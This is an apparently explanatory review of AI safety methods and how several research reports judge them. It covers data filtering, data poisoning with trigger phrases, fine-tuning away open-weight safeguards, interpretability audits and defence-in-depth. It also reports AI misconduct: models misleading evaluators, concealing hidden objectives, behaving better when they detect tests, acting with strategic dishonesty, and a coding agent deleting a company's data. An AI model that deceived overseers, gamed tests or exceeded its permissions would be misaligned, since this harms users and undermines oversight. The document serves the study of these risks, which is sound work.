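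This result is weaker evidence that filtering would stop a determined attacker, because the whole attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable text would be the larger obstacle, because the dataset they used and its exam questions had cost over $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues are less sure that the need for data would hold attackers back, and point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

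Filtering does not seem to prevent some harms. In studies that filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for specialised facts because these come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be offensive without any particular knowledge. Hacking poses a different problem, since the knowledge needed to attack a computer system is often also needed to defend it.

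It is also unclear how well the result carries over to leading models. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models that had not been trained as chatbots. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, a much more capable model that the company released for download in 2025. The details of the filter may explain the difference, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to check.

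O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents containing false information about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess.

### Poisoned data

A filter that looks for dangerous subjects may also miss documents that an attacker has planted. In data poisoning, the attacker publishes text hoping that a developer will collect it for training. A model trained on the text learns to associate a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with behaviour the attacker wants. The model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

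*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on between 6 and 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up around one millionth of the largest training set. This result contradicts the assumption in earlier research that attackers would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

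Filtering is much harder when an attack needs only 250 documents. An attacker who planted 25,000 could succeed even if filters removed 99% of them. The experiments used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the number might change at larger scales, but the trend up to 13 billion parameters gives no reason to expect that attacks will become harder.

### Models that anyone can download

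A company that runs its model on its own computers controls who may fine-tune it. It can also add filters, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out to be harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew and replaced an update to GPT-4o that had flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

None of this works for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Users can switch off the filters, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that people download the larger version of gpt-oss more than three million times a month, and that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

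The difference between suppressing and removing a capability matters most for open-weight models. A suppressed capability can stay suppressed on a company's own servers as long as nobody finds a jailbreak, but once the weights are public, anyone who can run a short fine-tuning job can restore it. Only safeguards inside the weights remain, and of those that researchers have tested, filtering the training data lasts longest.

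The obvious precaution is for developers to test malicious fine-tuning on their own models before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and reported that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test.

### Does looking inside a model help defenders?

The 2025 report suggested that interpretability research might eventually help defenders of closed models more than attackers, because only the defenders can study the models' internal workings. At the time, developers had used such research to build new defences, and attackers had used it to learn that models represent refusal internally in a simple way that is easy to exploit.

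Developers of closed models have since begun to use this advantage. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that read the model's activations for signs of cyberabuse. Outsiders can see neither the activations nor the classifiers, so attackers have less to target. But OpenAI introduced the classifiers alongside other improvements, including more automated searches for jailbreaks, and its description does not separate their effects. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still thought such monitors lacked robustness.

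Secrecy also gives a closed model only limited protection, because attackers can study the internals of a similar open-weight model and try what they learn on the closed one. Many attacks require no knowledge of a model's internals, as participants in the 2025 competition showed. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. This fits Bengio's suggestion, but filters and monitoring could account for much of the gap. His idea remains plausible, but nobody has yet shown that interpretability gives closed models their advantage.

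### Defence-in-depth

Every safeguard has weaknesses, so developers now commonly use several together, an approach called defence-in-depth. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that screen prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The system can then refuse a flagged prompt or pass it to a less capable model. OpenAI combines its models' own refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse.

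How much the layers help depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose each layer alone lets through 10% of attacks. If three layers fail independently, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if 5% of attacks beat every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest, together they let through just over 5%.

| How the layers fail | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
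|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% of attacks beat every layer | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Always on the same attacks | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, three layers let through 50 times as many attacks as they would if they failed independently, and adding a fourth would make almost no difference. Overlapping failures like these are likely when developers train a model and its filters on the same known attacks, since both may then miss the same new one. An attacker can also cause the overlap deliberately by designing an attack to break each layer in turn.

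The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, in the graphical-interface test VentureBeat described, extra safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a real improvement, but the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed.

Layered defences work best when they cover different weaknesses. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had learned little about biological threats, but could still answer questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking prevented this, while filtering withstood the fine-tuning that defeats circuit breaking. When the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the passage, every defence they tested failed.

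## How AI laboratories and other research agendas judge the same methods

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published an account of its approach to safety in 2025. They agree with much of what Bengio wrote about individual methods, but they focus much of their attention on AI systems far more capable than today's, while his verdict is about models already in use.

### Present models and much stronger ones

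Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes problems that the company's Alignment Science team would like other researchers to work on. The team thinks that fairly superficial tests are enough to assure the safety of current chatbots. Its main reason for thinking that these systems pose no catastrophic risk is that they lack the necessary capabilities, such as doing novel research or manipulating large numbers of people, not that training works especially well.

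That reassurance had already weakened by July 2026. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), several developers reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

Once a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a developer needs other grounds for confidence. These include alignment, meaning the model behaves as people intend, and control, meaning safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause harm. Anthropic's team wants more research on both. A monitor that works well on average may still fail in the cases that matter, because a misbehaving model might trick it, or collude with it if the monitor is also an untrustworthy AI.

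The team also explains why success with today's models may not last. Human overseers sometimes give an answer more reward than they would if they knew whether it was correct. A model that cannot predict these mistakes does best by trying to be right, but a model that can predict them can get more reward by seeking out questions on which people are easy to fool. Wen and colleagues found that even small models learned to mislead evaluators, so this is not only a problem for the distant future.

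Anthropic and the International AI Safety Report agree almost completely on unlearning. Anthropic's team calls the problem "largely unsolved" because people can still extract the supposedly forgotten information quite easily. Anthropic's older *Core views on AI safety* acknowledged, about training in general, that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems robustly helpful, honest and harmless. The International AI Safety Report's verdict is harsher because it covers even ordinary chatbots and obvious harms.

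Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, deals mainly with future systems that could match skilled people at most cognitive tasks. It proposes two lines of defence against a misaligned model. Developers first try to train the model well, using AI to help people supervise it. They then treat it as a possibly untrustworthy insider, limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues present this as a research agenda, not a finished solution, and their inclusion of the second defence suggests that they do not expect training to be reliable.

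Their plan assumes that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps, so that developers can test safety methods on one generation before they need them for the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the same assumption. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a single abrupt change. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that releasing each one helps make the next safer. Anthropic's argument about R − R* is a reason for caution, because a model's capabilities could improve smoothly while its behaviour changed suddenly, at the point where exploiting its overseers became easier than doing the task.

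OpenAI relies on several layers of defence for present models and doubts that any single intervention will be "the solution". Bengio saw developers adopting this strategy, called defence-in-depth, in November 2025. OpenAI also warns against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned models by default, because lessons from earlier models may not apply to later ones.

OpenAI is more hopeful about much stronger models. It believes developers can use AI's increasing intelligence to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), though it acknowledges this is unproven. It points out that AI-written critiques have helped people notice flaws and that its o1 model's reasoning improved the model's own alignment. Neither result involved the most important case, a system more capable than its human overseers in every area.

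### What OpenAI has found since

OpenAI later worked with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to train o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The models then withheld or distorted relevant information about 30 times less often, according to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, but some serious failures remained. The models also often detected that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

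OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. When staff used it internally, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, started monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Gradual deployment worked much as OpenAI says it should, but this depended on the failures happening inside the company and on somebody noticing them.

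OpenAI's *Research and releases*, a list of its recent work, includes findings about unauthorised model activity that affected Australian government websites. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

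### Interpretability

The laboratories and the International AI Safety Report disagree most about the value of examining a model's internal workings. A single number in a model's activations often responds to many unrelated subjects, so researchers look for combinations of these numbers, called features, that have a clearer meaning.

One way to find features is to train a small network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activations, h, as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

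h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current text, and b is a constant. If ĥ is the network's reconstruction of h, training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ( |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ| )

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The rest of the formula pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. The value of λ sets the balance between these two aims.

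Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents. They can test the guess by adding a multiple of d to the activations as the model writes. If the model's behaviour changes in the expected way, the feature probably plays the role they guessed. In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model started to describe itself as the bridge.

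Features can also help with audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that aim. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three that had access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, so their success was only partly due to interpretability.

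Anthropic has since made interpretability part of its safety checks before some releases. Before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers found internal patterns linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone.

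The 2026 report nevertheless describes such methods as uncommon and not known to be competitive with simpler ones. The simplest alternative is to have a person or another model read the output. Another is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on labelled activations to detect one thing, such as insecure code. Developers can use a probe without working out what thousands of features mean. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes detected harmful intent better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, so it reduced its work on autoencoders.

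Casper and Mindermann also doubt that the newer techniques are broadly more useful than these simpler ones, though they know of developers using the newer ones to supplement safety tests.

In 2025, Anthropic's team thought that probes, which monitor a model's activations, needed more research before developers could rely on them in production. Researchers usually have to train probes on invented examples of bad behaviour, which may differ from real cases. By late 2026, OpenAI was using probes in its products to interrupt some forbidden behaviour as it happened.

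Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Anthropic has shown that a model's internals can reveal something important, while Casper and Mindermann want to know whether they reveal anything that a method that needs fewer resources would miss. The Sonnet 4.5 result answers this well for one kind of problem, but one successful audit is little evidence of how often audits fail. Finding a problem also does not fix it. Developers could train the model until the warning sign disappears, but the model might just learn to hide the problem. Casper and Mindermann similarly warn that models may learn to obscure their written reasoning if training puts pressure on it.

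### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities that came out of a meeting of AI scientists in April 2025. The first edition divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended a second meeting in May 2026. The new edition, released that July, adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents had convinced the contributors that prevention was not enough.

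Section 2 of the new edition explicitly corresponds to Section 3.4.1 of the International AI Safety Report. Casper and Mindermann list the advantages and challenges of each group of methods there, and do the same for scalable oversight in their section on control.

| Method | Advantage | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pre-training data | Limits dangerous knowledge effectively | Experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error |
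| Improving truthfulness | Researchers can measure false statements and are reducing them | Some recent models have been strategically dishonest |
| Removing or limiting dangerous capabilities | Developers have many techniques to choose from | The techniques are not always reliable or practical |
| Training against attacks | Attackers need much more effort than before | Experts and algorithms still get through consistently |
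| Verifying safety mathematically | Could give strong assurances for some systems | Not practical for leading models |
| Interpretability | May expose deception that other methods miss | Its unique practical value is unclear |
| Scalable oversight | Can contribute to a structured argument that a system is safe | May help developers build models that people cannot monitor |

Most of these judgements are close to Bengio's. The one on scalable oversight goes further and conflicts with the laboratories' plans. A company that finds a better way to supervise models on difficult tasks can also use it to train more capable models. Casper and Mindermann warn of "safetywashing", in which researchers justify work on safety grounds although it has no overall safety benefit. They also point out that developers increasingly rely on AI overseers whose own alignment nobody has verified.

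OpenAI, by contrast, looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. The two positions are compatible if a company uses better oversight to make its existing models safer before training stronger ones, but competition may push companies to train the stronger models first.

### Immature methods or poor adoption?

Casper and Mindermann add that developers often fail to use the methods they have, whereas Bengio's verdict could give the impression that the main obstacle is a lack of good ones. In their executive summary, they write that "many" recent incidents were preventable with existing methods. In Section 2, they claim only that "some" were "likely" preventable through prompting, fine-tuning, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and monitoring.

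The cautious version is easier to defend because neither passage includes a count of the incidents or a case-by-case analysis of what would have happened with better safeguards. But the document contains examples that make the claim plausible.

The best example of uneven adoption of safeguards is "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse these requests, but some commercial providers lack effective safeguards. When one company can prevent most of a harm and a competitor does not, adoption is clearly part of the problem. Casper and Mindermann regard the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature, and see standardisation and adoption as the main constraints.

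Another example is the AI coding agent that wiped a software company's data in July 2025. A developer can prevent such an accident by denying the model permission to delete anything important, even if the model's judgement is imperfect.

Other incidents are harder to classify. Chatbots have reinforced the harmful beliefs of vulnerable users, sometimes with fatal results. Better testing and monitoring might have caught some of these cases. However, chatbots tend to agree with people partly because they are trained on human approval, and researchers have no complete remedy for that. Misuse of open-weight models is a separate problem, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

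The claim about preventable incidents is consistent with the verdict that no method is reliable. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests, half to developers who use a safeguard and half to developers who do not. If the safeguard stops 80% of the requests it screens, 600 of the 1,000 succeed. Improving the safeguard to stop 95% would reduce that number to 525, while getting every developer to adopt the original version would reduce it to 200.

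Better methods matter most when a single successful attack could be disastrous, because adopting existing methods is not enough. For a request that could help someone start a pandemic, 200 successful attacks are far too many, and an attacker who fails can try again. Better adoption helps most with common harms that developers already know how to reduce.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) supports both sides of this argument. The panel's 40 members say that keeping AI agents controllable, and ensuring that they behave as intended and do not deceive evaluators, are unsolved problems. For closed models, they judge that developers have the greatest ability to prevent misuse, but that this ability is "currently insufficient". Their central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

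The panel also finds that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. Companies design many of the tests for their own models and choose most of the data that government experts see, whereas drug and aircraft makers face independent assessment. If a company neglects a known safeguard, outsiders may therefore not notice until something goes wrong.

The United Nations panel also writes that most of the instruments needed to govern AI already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. These instruments are laws, standards and company policies, not training methods. The panel counted more than 40 types but found little evidence of how well they work in practice, so applying them more widely might help a great deal or very little.

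### How independent is the agreement?

The same people helped write several of these documents. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee. Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the 2025 report, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, were the lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, along with Oskar Galeev. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the 2026 report, and Leslie Teo, a member of the UN panel, also contributed to the Consensus.

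The documents also draw on one another and on some of the same research. Casper and Mindermann describe the Consensus as a synthesis that takes research proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other sources. The United Nations panel cites the 2026 report when it says that assurances depend on developers' goodwill. Casper is an author of *Deep Ignorance*, which both the 2026 report and the Consensus use as their main evidence that filtering withstands tampering. The Consensus also cites Bengio's own proposal for a "Scientist AI" when it suggests using non-agentic AI to check the actions of agents.

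This overlap does not make the conclusions wrong. Specialists in a small field often serve on the same committees, and more than 100 other people could object to the wording of the Consensus. But the documents should not be counted as separate confirmations. If n reports are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. With a correlation of 0.7, four reports are worth only about 1.3 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be small.

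The laboratories' statements are better support, though their staff are not wholly separate either, since employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed to the 2026 Consensus in a personal capacity. Companies have a commercial reason to present their products as safe, so an admission that their methods fall short is some evidence that they do. It is weaker evidence when it concerns future systems, because a warning about superintelligence can also advertise how powerful a company expects its products to become.

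The strongest support comes from results that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the field. OpenAI had little to gain by reporting that its long-running model had failed in ways its existing pre-release tests missed. The thousands of successful attacks in the 2025 public competition are also persuasive, because participants had to make the models fail, whatever they thought about AI safety.
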